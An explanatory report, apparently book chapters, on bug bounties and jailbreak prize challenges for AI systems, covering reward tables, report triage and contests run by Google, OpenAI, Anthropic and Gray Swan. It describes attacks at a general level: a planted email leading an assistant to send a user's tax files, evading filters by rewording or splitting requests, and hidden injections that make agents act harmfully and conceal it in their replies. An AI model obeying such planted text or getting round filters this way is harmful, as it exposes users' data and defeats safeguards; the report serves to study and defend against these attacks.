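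The firm could also tighten permissions so that the assistant needs its owner's approval to send files to a new address. This is usually the most dependable fix because it works even when the model has been fooled. But the owner may approve the request without reading it, or the attacker may get the assistant to copy the figures into a calendar invitation instead. Every permission the firm removes also makes the assistant less useful.

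A filter is a separate program, often another AI model, that looks for dangerous text going into or out of the main model. Anthropic uses such filters, called classifiers, to block cyberattack requests in Fable 5. Attackers can try to get past a filter by rewording a request, translating it or splitting it into harmless-looking parts. A stricter filter catches more of these variants but also blocks more harmless requests.

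Retraining can make the model less likely to obey instructions that arrive in someone else's email, but it seldom rules this out. If retraining cuts an attack's success rate from 60% to 5%, most attempts will fail, but someone who makes 100 attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once. A later version of the model may also lose some of the resistance.

Checking a fix takes even more repetition than checking the report. To be 95% confident that an attack now works less than 1% of the time, staff would need to see it fail about 300 times in a row. That result would apply only to the wording they tested.

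### When a report is closed

A firm may mark a report "resolved" because the exact wording no longer works, because the whole type of attack works less often, or because a successful attack can no longer do much damage. The researcher can't tell which from the label alone. This ambiguity could explain disputes like the one over the jailbreak that Anthropic allegedly marked as resolved but that later worked again. Firms could prevent some of these disputes by stating which model version they tested and the attack's success rate before and after the change.

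An attack can fall below the 50% threshold without being fully fixed. If OpenAI reduced an attack's success rate from 60% to 30%, a researcher who reported it again would no longer meet the standard, even though the attack would still work 30% of the time.

Bounty rules tend to assume a more definite kind of repair. ITPro reports that OpenAI's safety bounty requires a problem to have clear recommended steps or mitigations, and that OpenAI pays for "bug fixes", not "general product improvements". Retraining a model to be more careful sounds like a general improvement, so a researcher would do better to recommend a tighter permission. Google's 2020 requirement for a change to product code would also be awkward, since a firm can retrain a model without changing the code around it.

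Some evidence suggests that reported flaws in AI software often go unfixed, although most of it concerns ordinary bugs. Ayala and Garcia (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories*, collected 6,427 reports from huntr, a bounty platform for open-source software. Maintainers had fixed 50.5% of the severity-rated flaws in AI and machine-learning projects, compared with 99.7% in other projects. Reviews of the AI reports took 86 days on average.

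Ayala and Garcia attribute the gap to the complexity of the patches. That explanation is doubtful, because the most common flaw in the AI projects, at 11.3%, was path traversal, a familiar bug that lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. Maintainers also had less time to fix the AI flaws, since the reports on AI projects date from September 2023 to February 2025 and those on other projects from September 2021 to September 2023. Between the two periods, the platform changed owners and began to specialise in AI. Users may not know about the unfixed flaws, because 44.4% of the AI flaws with an official catalogue number were missing from the US government's vulnerability database.

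### Machine-written reports

AI tools have made bug reports much easier to write, but checking them has not become easier to nearly the same degree. Before restructuring its bounty programme, GitHub reported, without giving figures, that submissions across the industry had grown significantly in a year and that many more of them showed no real security impact. Some came without a demonstration, some described attacks that proved unworkable when examined, and others covered problems on GitHub's published list of exclusions.

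GitHub uses AI in its own security work and welcomes AI-assisted reports from researchers who have reproduced the flaw themselves. It also asks for short reports, because long passages of generated background make the finding harder to locate.

*Next chapter* (Cassell, 2026), published on 22 July 2026, set out the rules for splitting GitHub's bug bounty program into public and invitation-only tiers, which took effect five days later. Researchers can qualify for the invitation-only tier with one critical-severity finding, two high, four medium or seven low. In the public tier, newcomers can make up to four submissions before they need a sufficient report-quality score on HackerOne.

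The limit spares GitHub from having to guess whether a person or a machine wrote a report. Someone who sends four careless reports runs out of chances either way. The limit could still exclude useful people, especially those who are good at manipulating language models but have no record in conventional bug hunting.

Google's first step, in March 2026, was to require stronger proof for some open-source projects, such as a patch that the project had already accepted or a crash reproduced with Google's automated testing service. Google complained at the time of hallucinated bugs and others with little security impact. CSO Online (2026) described the new requirement as a refusal to accept AI-generated submissions, but the statement it quotes is about the quality of the proof, not who or what wrote the report.

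The stricter rules evidently did not reduce the number of reports enough. On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Google blaming a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google has not said how many it received or how many were valid, but has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

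The pause is narrower than some headlines suggest. Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, notes that Google still accepts reports of supply-chain flaws, which could let an attacker tamper with software before it reaches users. Flaws closely linked to its AI products go to the separate AI bounty. Under the 2025 rules, the programme's top reward of $31,337 was for supply-chain flaws, and product vulnerabilities could earn at most $7,500, though Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, mentions the top reward as one of the losses to researchers.

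Valid reports can also be a problem. HackerOne also paused the Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards reports of flaws in widely used open-source software. In a statement quoted in Briefly's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts*, it said that AI-assisted research had made discovery broader and faster, and that the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had "substantively shifted". Better triage would not solve this, because fixing a genuine flaw takes a maintainer even more time than dismissing a false report.

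Many AI-assisted findings are real. Garland reports that AI recently identified more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in Linux. Google's AI agents have found bugs that people had missed for years, and Keverenge (2026) notes in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that the company spent much of 2026 praising such tools. A team that used AI to speed up its search also found the flaw that Amazon confirmed in its Model Context Protocol server.

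The difference lies largely in how a tool's findings are handled before anyone reports them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, that is at most one report for every twenty findings. This is not an error rate, because some of the other findings may have been duplicates or real but trivial bugs. But it suggests how much work a bounty hunter leaves to the firm by submitting everything an AI tool produces.

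Evans (2026) reports in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* that more GitHub projects are opening private reporting channels and that researchers are using them at record scale. During its pause, Google is directing people to its other bounties and to a programme that pays for security improvements to its open-source projects, so maintainers at least get some fixes along with the reports.

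Firms will find it harder to demand this kind of proof for flaws in AI models. A memory bug either crashes the program or doesn't, so a computer can check thousands of reports overnight, but a report of a hijacked agent needs repeated runs and someone to judge the result. An outsider also cannot submit a patch to a model they have no access to. And an AI tool can produce hundreds of wordings of the same attack, each of which looks like a new report until a triager compares them.

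## How rewards are set

Once a triager has confirmed a flaw and rated its severity, the firm usually looks up the reward in a price table. The table gives a base price for each type of flaw and level of product importance, which staff then adjust for factors such as the quality of the report. Firms use the same method for AI flaws, but their prices vary widely, sometimes between two programmes at the same firm.

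### From base price to reward

Google publishes an unusually detailed reward table for its general bounty, which covers its websites and apps. The rewards below come from the rules in force in February 2025.

| What the flaw allows | Most sensitive products | Ordinary Google products | Low-priority products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code on Google's servers | $101,010 | $75,000 | $1,337 to $5,000 |
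| Reaching users' most sensitive personal data | $50,000 | $31,337 | $500 |
| Running code in a victim's browser | $20,000 | $10,000 | $200 |

The product can matter more than the flaw. A way to run code in a victim's browser is worth a hundred times as much on the most sensitive sites as on the least important ones. (Some of the odd amounts are a joke, since 1337 and 31337 are old hacker spellings of "elite".)

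Google then works out the reward roughly like this:

reward = base price after downgrades × quality factor + any bonus

A downgrade lowers the reward by a fixed step, so $5,000 always becomes $3,133.70. Google applies one, for example, if the impact is minor or if the victim has to do a lot to make the attack work. The quality factor was 0.5 for a poor report, 1 for a good one and 1.5 for an exceptional one. An exceptional report had to include a root-cause analysis and a proposed patch or other effective mitigation. Bonuses apply to particular products for a limited time. Under Google's *Bonus Awards Rules*, a 50% bonus on a $1,000 reward adds $500.

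Google gives examples of how these adjustments work. In one, an attacker could exploit a flaw on an acquired company's website only after a million requests. Google cuts the base reward from $500 to $200 because the attack is impractical, then raises it to $300 for an exceptional report. At the high end, an exceptional report of a way to run code on the server behind Google's login page earns $101,010 × 1.5, or $151,515.

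A researcher who finds a flaw in an AI model would struggle to earn the top quality factor under rules like these. She cannot see the model's parameters, so she can only guess at the root cause, and she has no code to patch. Her best chance would be to propose a mitigation outside the model, such as requiring an email assistant to get its owner's approval before sending a file to a new address.

A price table makes rewards consistent and lets researchers estimate what a report might earn, but it does not explain how the base prices were chosen. Google publishes no calculation showing why a base price is $75,000 rather than $40,000, and its panel keeps full discretion over the final amount.

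Programmes also reward researchers in ways other than paying them. Google lists successful researchers on a public leaderboard, occasionally sends them branded gifts, and doubles any reward they donate to charity. A report that only leads Google to improve its documentation may earn credit and nothing else. Public credit can help a researcher find work or get into a private programme, but it is little use to someone bound by a non-disclosure agreement.

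### One price list or two

Piao and colleagues found 33 programmes with public prices for AI flaws. Of these, 20 used the same severity levels and rewards for AI flaws as for any others. The other 13 priced AI flaws separately, with nine offering more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity and four offering less. None of the 33 offered more for an AI flaw than for the most severe conventional one.

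The nine firms that offer higher rewards often classify their AI products as "core assets", so the extra money may reflect the importance of the product more than the type of flaw. A firm that depends on its chatbot would want to hear about any serious flaw in it, including an ordinary one such as a broken login page.

A single price list does not guarantee equal treatment either. Suppose a firm pays $10,000 for a critical flaw and $500 for a low-severity one, whatever the technique. If its severity scale was designed for ordinary software, a flaw that makes a chatbot give instructions for making a poison would score near zero. The researcher who reported it would get $500 at most, and the firm would still count among the 20 with equal prices.

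The count of four firms that pay less for AI flaws also leaves out flaws that earn no reward. Piao and colleagues looked only at programmes that pay for some AI flaws, and many of those exclude jailbreaks and hallucinations. If these exclusions counted as rewards of zero, the count would be far higher than four.

These prices change often. Piao and colleagues recorded 205 changes to AI rules, 36 of which concerned rewards. Most of those 36 came after the firm involved had decided which flaws to accept. In 2024, some vendors introduced prices for specific problems such as bias and the misuse of generated content.

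### Google's prices for AI flaws

Google is among the firms that set separate rewards for AI flaws. When it opened its AI bounty in October 2025, it sorted its AI products into three tiers. According to SecurityWeek, the flagship tier covers AI features in Google Search, the Gemini apps and core Workspace applications such as Gmail and Drive. The standard tier includes the developer tool AI Studio and the coding agent Jules. The third tier covers most other AI features.

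Google pays the most for flaws that allow rogue actions in a victim's account, with a base reward of $20,000 in a flagship product and $15,000 in a standard one. Flaws that let an attacker steal sensitive data earn up to $15,000 in either tier and up to $10,000 in the third tier. McDade (2025), in *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*, gives a maximum of $5,000 for flaws that let someone steal a model or help someone run a phishing attack.

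Google multiplies rewards for AI reports by a quality factor of 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2, a much narrower range than in its general rules of February 2025. Report quality can therefore lower or raise the two highest prices for rogue actions by 20%.

| Rogue action in… | Poor report (0.8) | Good report (1.0) | Exceptional report (1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a flagship product | $16,000 | $20,000 | $24,000 |
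| a standard product | $12,000 | $15,000 | $18,000 |

The highest figure here is $24,000, but news reports at the launch gave a maximum of $30,000. TechRadar attributed the difference to bonuses for both quality and novelty. A quality factor of 1.2 raises $20,000 to $24,000, so the novelty bonus would have to add another 25%, or $6,000. The old quality factor of 1.5 would also have raised $20,000 to $30,000, but it would have left no room for a novelty bonus. Few reports will be both exceptional and new in kind, so it is safer for a researcher to plan on $20,000 or less.

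The narrower range makes sense now that AI tools can write a polished report in seconds. An exceptional report earned three times as much as a poor one about the same flaw under the old factors and earns one and a half times as much under the new ones, so more of the reward now depends on the flaw itself.

In the email case, an attacker plants a message to steal a woman's tax files. If the assistant is part of Gmail, the table classes this as theft of sensitive data from a flagship product, worth $15,000 before adjustments. The researcher could also argue that it was a rogue action worth $20,000, because the assistant sent an email that its owner never approved. Google has one panel for all AI reports and promises to pay the highest reward that the abuse and security prices allow.

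The researcher might have earned more for the same files by reaching them through an ordinary bug. Under Google's general rules of February 2025, a broken access check that exposed users' most sensitive personal data, which would probably include tax files, earned $31,337 in an ordinary product and $50,000 in a more sensitive one. Part of the gap is reasonable, because a broken access check may expose every user at once, while a planted message works only if the victim asks the assistant to read it. The rules also reduce the reward for attacks that need significant help from the victim. But summarizing email is a normal use of the assistant, so asking for a summary hardly seems like significant help.

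Google also offers surprisingly little for reports of model theft, given that its own property is at stake. It offers four times as much for reports of a rogue action against one of its users. Google may think that an outsider is unlikely to steal a whole model through a product's public features, or that the flaws that would allow this belong in its conventional programme, which pays far more for finding a way to run code on a server.

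### OpenAI's increase of November 2026

OpenAI's first bounty program, launched in April 2023, paid from $200 to $20,000, as ITPro's *OpenAI to pay up to $20k in rewards* reported at the time. In March 2025, OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* announced a new maximum of $100,000.

The November 2026 increase mostly affected rewards below the maximum, and the base reward for an exceptional critical flaw is still at most $100,000. According to Pogorelec, the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product, such as ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex, can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000.

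Bonuses can raise an exceptional reward to nearly $172,000 (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*). This total combines bonuses for quality, loyalty and campaigns (Schock, 2026, *OpenAI zahlt Sicherheitsforschern deutlich mehr*).

OpenAI multiplies the base reward for a high-quality report, which mainly means one with a reliable demonstration. The loyalty scheme has five tiers, with larger bonuses at the higher ones. Campaigns are short periods when researchers can earn money from a separate pool by testing a newly launched feature.

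To illustrate with invented rates, suppose a researcher finds a critical flaw in a new ChatGPT feature and OpenAI sets the base reward at $20,000. A quality multiplier of 1.25 raises that to $25,000. A loyalty bonus of $2,000 and a campaign bonus of $3,000 bring the total to $30,000. A newcomer who reported the same flaw a month after the campaign, without a reliable demonstration, would get $20,000. At the real maximum, the bonuses add about 72% to the base.

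The quality multiplier is the easiest of these to justify, because a working demonstration saves OpenAI's engineers time. The loyalty bonus is more debatable. It encourages experienced people to keep testing OpenAI's products, and it may help to keep out careless machine-written reports, since nobody reaches a high tier by sending them. But it pays people for their history instead of the danger of the flaw, so someone new to bug bounties who is very good at manipulating language models would earn less for the same discovery.

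Campaign pools help OpenAI direct researchers' attention to new features when they are most likely to contain undiscovered flaws. The pools may also limit its spending. If OpenAI divides a fixed pool among all valid reports, researchers cannot know their share until the campaign ends.

OpenAI also applied the new rates to some older reports. Anyone still waiting for a reward gets the new rate, and anyone who received one in the 30 days before the announcement gets the difference. A researcher who received $5,000 in October for a flaw now worth $18,000 would get another $13,000. This is fair to people who reported promptly, and it gives researchers less reason to delay reporting a flaw when they expect rates to rise.

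OpenAI's safety bounty pays much less than its security bounty. When the safety bounty opened in March 2026, the journalist Tom Quinn reported its maximum as $7,500, compared with $100,000 for the security bounty. Accounts of the November increase describe only the security bounty, so the $7,500 maximum probably still applies.

The comparison with $100,000 exaggerates how unequal the two programmes were at first, because few security flaws are exceptional. If the midpoint for critical flaws rose fourfold, as the average did, it was below $7,500 before November, because the new maximum is $30,000. In March, the best safety report may therefore have earned about as much as a typical critical security report. OpenAI has since raised its security rewards but apparently not its safety rewards, so the top safety reward is now a quarter of the top ordinary reward for a critical security flaw.

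This makes it more important how a report is classified. OpenAI's staff can move reports between the two programmes. A researcher who shows that an attacker's text can make an agent leak a user's private files now has a strong financial reason to argue that the problem is a security flaw.

### Other published prices

Meta offers between $500 and $30,000 for flaws in its AI products, and its maximum matches the one reported for Google's AI bounty. Piao and colleagues quote a Meta policy under which staff start from a payout and make deductions, for example if the exposed material was meant to be open to automated copying. xAI sets rewards for conventional security flaws with a risk matrix, which combines a flaw's impact with its likelihood. GitHub's invitation-only tier pays at least $30,000 for a critical flaw, as much as OpenAI's highest ordinary reward.

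HackerOne suggests fixed payments for safety problems, which avoid arguments over whether a forbidden answer was worth $1,000 or $1,500. Once a problem has reached its severity level, fixed payments also give the researcher no reason to look for a more dangerous version.

The table below compares the main AI rewards with the largest conventional ones. It includes dates because several of these figures have changed within a year.

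| Programme | Flaw | Highest reward | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety bounty | Any accepted safety or abuse problem | $7,500 | March 2026 |
| Google AI bounty | Theft of a model | $5,000 | October 2025 |
| Google AI bounty | Theft of sensitive data | $15,000 | October 2025 |
| Google AI bounty | Rogue action in a flagship product | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | October 2025 |
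| OpenAI security bounty | Critical flaw in a core product | $30,000 before bonuses | November 2026 |
| OpenAI security bounty | Exceptional critical flaw | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | November 2026 |
| Google Chrome | Full chain of flaws | $250,000 before bonuses | Spring 2026 |
| Google Cloud | Full administrative control | $250,000 | November 2026 |
| Google Android | Attack on the Pixel security chip | $1.5 million | Spring 2026 |

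OpenAI's security bounty covers an AI company's products, but mostly for conventional security flaws. Only the first four rows list rewards for flaws in AI itself, and none exceeds $30,000.

### The largest conventional prizes

Google offers $1.5 million for taking over the Titan M, the chip that protects the most sensitive data on its Pixel phones. The attack must persist on the device and be "zero-click", meaning it works without any action by the phone's owner. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that Google raised the prize from $1 million in spring 2026. The same attack without persistence earns up to $750,000.

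Google pays up to $250,000 for a full chain in Chrome, which is a series of flaws that together let an attacker escape the browser's protective layers. TechRadar's *Google will now pay up to $1.5 million* adds that a researcher can earn a further $250,128 by defeating MiraclePtr, a memory protection in Chrome. *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google also introduced a $250,000 reward for research that leads to full administrative control in its cloud.

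Google's maximum reward for an AI flaw is 12% of its maximum for Chrome and 2% of its maximum for Android. Those ratios are weak evidence of how Google values AI flaws in general, because the attacks differ in both effort and effect. A full chain may take several separate discoveries and months of work and gives the attacker nearly everything on the machine, while a rogue action may take one well-written email and gives the attacker whatever the assistant had permission to do.

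The middle of the scale offers a fairer comparison. In February 2025, Google paid $20,000 for a way to run code in a victim's browser on one of its most sensitive sites. This lets an attacker act in the victim's account. A rogue action in a flagship AI product has a similar effect and the same base reward.

The maximum reward could rise as agents gain more permissions. An attack that took over thousands of people's assistants without the users doing anything could cause as much damage as many browser exploits do. Google's highest AI reward in October 2025 included nothing extra for an attack on that scale.

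### Cheaper bugs in 2026

In spring 2026, Google raised its Android prizes but cut many of its Chrome rewards. The cuts mainly affected memory-safety bugs, in which a program reads or writes parts of the computer's memory that it shouldn't access. The base reward dropped to $500, with multipliers for bugs that an attacker could easily reach or exploit. Researchers pointed out that some rewards had fallen to a tenth of their previous value. After a surge of AI-driven submissions, Google also phased out bonuses it had introduced a year earlier.

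Google gave two main reasons. For Android, it said it was prioritising flaws that "remain more challenging for automated AI tooling to find". For Chrome, it said that AI had made long, detailed write-ups effortless to produce and that Google's own tools could now explain bugs and suggest fixes, so it wanted short reports with proof that the bug existed. For Android, however, Google strongly encourages researchers to include a patch.

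These changes combine pricing a bug by the damage it could do with pricing it by how hard it is to find. A memory bug in Chrome is at least as dangerous as it was before AI tools, and arguably more so, because criminals can use the tools too. But an outsider's report is worth less to Google than before if Google's own tools would soon have found the bug.

Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* quotes Google as saying that it expected its total rewards for 2026 to increase, even though a single report might earn less. Both can happen if Google receives many more valid reports or if more of the money goes to reports that earn high rewards.

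Google reversed part of the cuts within six months. On 13 October it quadrupled the base reward for memory bugs to $2,000, according to Gangwar's *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (2026). If an attacker can control what a bug writes to memory, the reward can now reach $20,000. A controlled read or a crash in one of the browser's main processes earns $4,000. Google also began paying $2,000 for medium-severity bugs unrelated to memory, and applied the new rates to reports submitted after 30 April that were still awaiting a decision.

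*Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the new scheme as focused on complex memory bugs. The reversal is only partial because a reward that had fallen to a tenth and then quadrupled would still be 40% of the original. The earlier $500 was evidently too little for the reports Google wanted. A skilled person may spend days showing what an attacker could do with a bug, and for $500 it makes more sense to submit the first crash an AI tool finds and move on to the next.

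The increase came less than two weeks after Google stopped accepting product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty because of invalid automated reports. The two decisions are compatible because Chrome has a large security team and automated ways of checking a crash, so it can reject bad reports with little effort and use money to attract good ones. Where checking takes a lot of work, a higher reward would mostly attract more reports to check.

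OpenAI faces the same large volume of AI-assisted research, and its engineers also use AI to find and reproduce flaws. But it raised its rewards at every level from medium up. Its quality multiplier and loyalty tiers give more money to people who have already shown that their reports are good, which partly serves the purpose that Google first tried to achieve with low base rewards.

### Why some AI flaws earn less

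Of the 33 programmes with public prices, nine pay more for AI flaws than for conventional ones, and four pay less. The largest AI rewards at Google and OpenAI are far below their largest conventional ones, and many firms pay nothing for jailbreaks. People have proposed several explanations for the lower rewards, but the evidence for them is uneven.

The best-supported explanation for lower AI rewards is that many AI flaws do less damage than a serious conventional bug, or damage that is harder to prove. Eight vendors cite a lack of demonstrated impact when they exclude AI flaws, making it the most common reason. Google's AI rewards also follow impact closely, with rogue actions at the top and minor problems far below. Impact can explain why no AI flaw earns as much as full control of a phone. It explains less well why stolen tax files might be worth $15,000 through a planted email and $50,000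 through a broken access check, since the owner loses the same files either way. The number of people at risk could account for the difference, but Google's AI prices do not show how much weight Google gives it.

**Easier discovery.** Piao and colleagues suggest that the four firms with lower prices may consider AI flaws easier to find, but they did not test this. More people can attempt a jailbreak than can take apart a browser, because a jailbreak attempt requires only typing. Google's cuts show that a firm will lower its prices when bugs become easier to find, but those cuts concerned ordinary bugs that AI tools can find, not flaws in AI systems. The argument also fails for the hardest AI attacks. Universal jailbreaks can take a skilled person weeks, which is one reason some firms offer special prizes for them.

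Rewards may depend partly on whether a flaw can be sold elsewhere. Someone who can take over a phone without its owner clicking anything may find other buyers, including brokers who sell such attacks to governments, so a firm that wants to hear about the flaw has to offer enough to compete. Google seems to have some concern about this, since its general rules normally deny a reward to anyone who reports through a vulnerability broker. A prompt injection is probably harder to sell, because it may stop working whenever the vendor updates the model. This explanation is plausible and fits the size of the Android prize, but no vendor has given it as a reason for its AI prices. The price tables can't be used to test it either, because they don't show what other buyers would pay.

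A firm may be reluctant to pay for reports of a problem it cannot fully solve. OpenAI gave this reason when it excluded model-safety issues in 2023, and TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reported that the company also said investigating them takes a great deal of specialist research. These statements are good evidence of why firms exclude some flaws altogether, but weaker evidence of why they pay little for the flaws they accept. OpenAI's safety bounty requires a report to recommend clear steps for a remedy, so the flaws that earn up to $7,500 should be among the more fixable ones.

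The programmes' newness may also affect their rewards. OpenAI's maximum for security flaws rose fivefold in its first two years, and Google reconsidered its Chrome prices in less than six months. Google had been running its general bounty since 2010 and could compare thousands of earlier reports when it set a price. A firm that opened a safety bounty in 2026 had far less evidence to use, and a low maximum limits the cost of guessing wrong. If this is part of the reason for OpenAI's $7,500 maximum, the company should raise it once it has seen enough reports to know what a good one is worth.

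## Prize challenges for breaking a model's safeguards

OpenAI offers up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic offers up to $35,000. Both amounts are more than Google's AI bounty pays for any flaw. The two rewards come from restricted programmes that grew out of prize challenges, which are contests with a much narrower task than a bounty.

In a prize challenge, the firm names a model, writes a list of forbidden questions and decides in advance what counts as success, usually a detailed answer to every question on the list. The contest has a closing date, and often only the first person to succeed gets the prize. A standing bounty, by contrast, accepts reports of any in-scope flaw in any listed product for as long as it stays open.

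The fixed list makes entries easier to judge. A single prize also limits the cost, however many people send in variations of one method.

In an early AI contest about bias, held in the summer of 2021, Twitter gave people about a week to look for harmful behaviour in the program that cropped photographs for its feed. Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student, won the first prize of $3,500 by showing that the program favoured faces edited to look younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Twitter wanted to learn about harms it had not thought of, so it could not list targets in advance, and judges scored each entry on how much harm it revealed. Jailbreak contests mostly set a fixed standard for success instead.

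### Anthropic's challenges

Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, from August 2024, offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak of safeguards that the company had not yet released. Anthropic already ran an invitation-only bounty for safety problems in its released models, so Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* slightly overstated the case when it reported that no technology company then had a formal process for paying people who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output.

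The maximum reward rose to $25,000 the following May, when Anthropic (2025) opened a round on unreleased classifiers (safety filters) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That round closed on 18 May, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new programme for Claude Opus 4. In its continuing programme, Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the resulting answers are. The programme has no closing date and more than one person can win, so it is close to a standing bounty for a single kind of flaw.

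Anthropic has published fuller results for two early tests than for any later one. The first, described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used the $15,000 reward. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by prototype classifiers. Participants counted as active if they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked at least three of them. To win, a participant had to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak, and nobody did. But the prototype also refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so Anthropic could not have used it in a product as it was.

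The company then improved the classifiers and invited the public to attack a demonstration version from 3 to 10 February 2025. The demonstration had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. Two days in, Anthropic announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

Nobody passed every level in the first five days, but four teams did in the last two days. One had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic called another team's jailbreak a borderline case because the team had to supply parts of the answer to pass the last question and change its method for some others. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the other two teams used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic awarded both advertised prizes and added $25,000 for the two teams that had won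 neither, bringing the total to $55,000.

Anthropic counted as participants only the 339 people who passed at least one level. They had more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. In all, 13,960 people tried the demonstration, in more than 800,000 chats and for an estimated 10,000 hours or more.

### Why the two tests had different results

The results look like opposites, but chance alone could account for much of the difference. Suppose that finding a universal jailbreak takes m hours of testing on average, and that every hour has the same small chance of success. The chance of finding none in h hours is then:

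P(none) = e^(−h/m)

The demonstration produced one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours. If that is the average time needed to find one, a 3,000-hour test would find nothing 44% of the time. The prototype could therefore have survived its test even if it was just as easy to break as the later version.

The filter in the first test was probably harder to break because it refused so much. On a sample of ordinary traffic, the improved version refused only 0.38 percentage points more than Claude with no classifiers. The first test therefore shows that a very strict filter withstood two months of attacks by invited specialists, but not that a filter users would tolerate could do the same. The demonstration is better evidence on that question.

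The demonstration was also easier than a real attack in two ways that Anthropic points out. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough to pass, while someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week so that everyone faced the same system. In normal use, it could have investigated people who kept triggering them and blocked their methods.

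The grader compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and about 10% of those for question 4. Anthropic estimates that a second run would have changed the outcome of only 0.26% of all submissions. Because a single pass could be worth $20,000, staff regraded the work of the two people who had reached the last level but failed it.

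### OpenAI's biology challenges

OpenAI's contests cover dangerous biological information. For example, OpenAI took applications for its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) from 23 April to 22 June 2026 and also invited people from its list of trusted biology testers. Everyone accepted had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The only target was GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of Codex.

OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that got the model to answer all five questions. The prompt had to work from a new chat and without triggering OpenAI's checks for forbidden content. OpenAI could give smaller awards for partial success but did not promise any.

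These conditions exclude many jailbreaks that would worry a biologist. A participant would not have been entitled to any money for a prompt that cleared only four of the five questions, for clearing all five with a different prompt for each, or for finding a successful prompt a day after the winner. Adding questions also makes the prize harder to win. If a prompt has an 80% chance of getting each answer, independently of the rest, it clears five questions in one run about 33% of the time and ten questions about 11%.

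OpenAI used ten questions in two earlier rounds, announced in *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025). Both rounds also offered a lower prize to the first team that needed more than one prompt.

| Model | Applications opened | Questions | Prize for one prompt | Prize for several prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 10 | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 10 | $25,000 | $10,000 |
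| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 | At OpenAI's discretion |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | Not stated | $50,000 | At OpenAI's discretion |

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the contest into an ongoing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward. Testing of GPT-5.5 continued until 27 July, five weeks after applications closed.

None of the four announcements gives the number of participants, the hours they spent or the names of any winners. In the July announcement, OpenAI doubled the reward for GPT-5.5 too, with less than three weeks of testing left. The prize had been reserved for the first winner, so doubling it would have been pointless if someone had already won. It was therefore probably still unclaimed, though OpenAI may instead have dropped the first-winner rule, which the announcement does not repeat.

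*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* criticises the GPT-5.5 round for being short, covering only one product, and admitting only people with relevant experience. The continuing programme addresses the complaint about time, but OpenAI still chooses who takes part.

### Contests run by Gray Swan

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs contests on a public website called the Arena, where people compete to make AI models break their rules. Developers pay for the prizes and supply the models.

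*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest from March and April 2025 with a prize pool of $171,800. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, sponsored it along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models acting as agents in 44 invented settings, such as a medical assistant that must not reveal another patient's records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded.

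The pool included prizes for the total number of successes, speed, and being first to break a given model. Software judged each entry first, and participants could appeal to experts from AISI. Anthropic and OpenAI offer no such appeal in the published rules of their own challenges.

A smaller contest followed in late 2025 for attacks hidden in material that an agent reads. The attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in most settings, keep the agent's final reply from revealing it. Prizes totaled $40,000. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report 464 participants, 13 models and 8,648 successful attacks. That is less than $5 of prize money per success, compared with $25,000 for a single prompt at OpenAI. Gray Swan's sponsors get thousands of examples to train and test against, while OpenAI wants to know whether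 anyone can pass one very strict test.

Gray Swan hid the names of the models from participants so that nobody could concentrate on a particular company's product. Afterwards, each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on models with public weights. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, received everything. The public got the testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. None of these attacks worked on the closed models.

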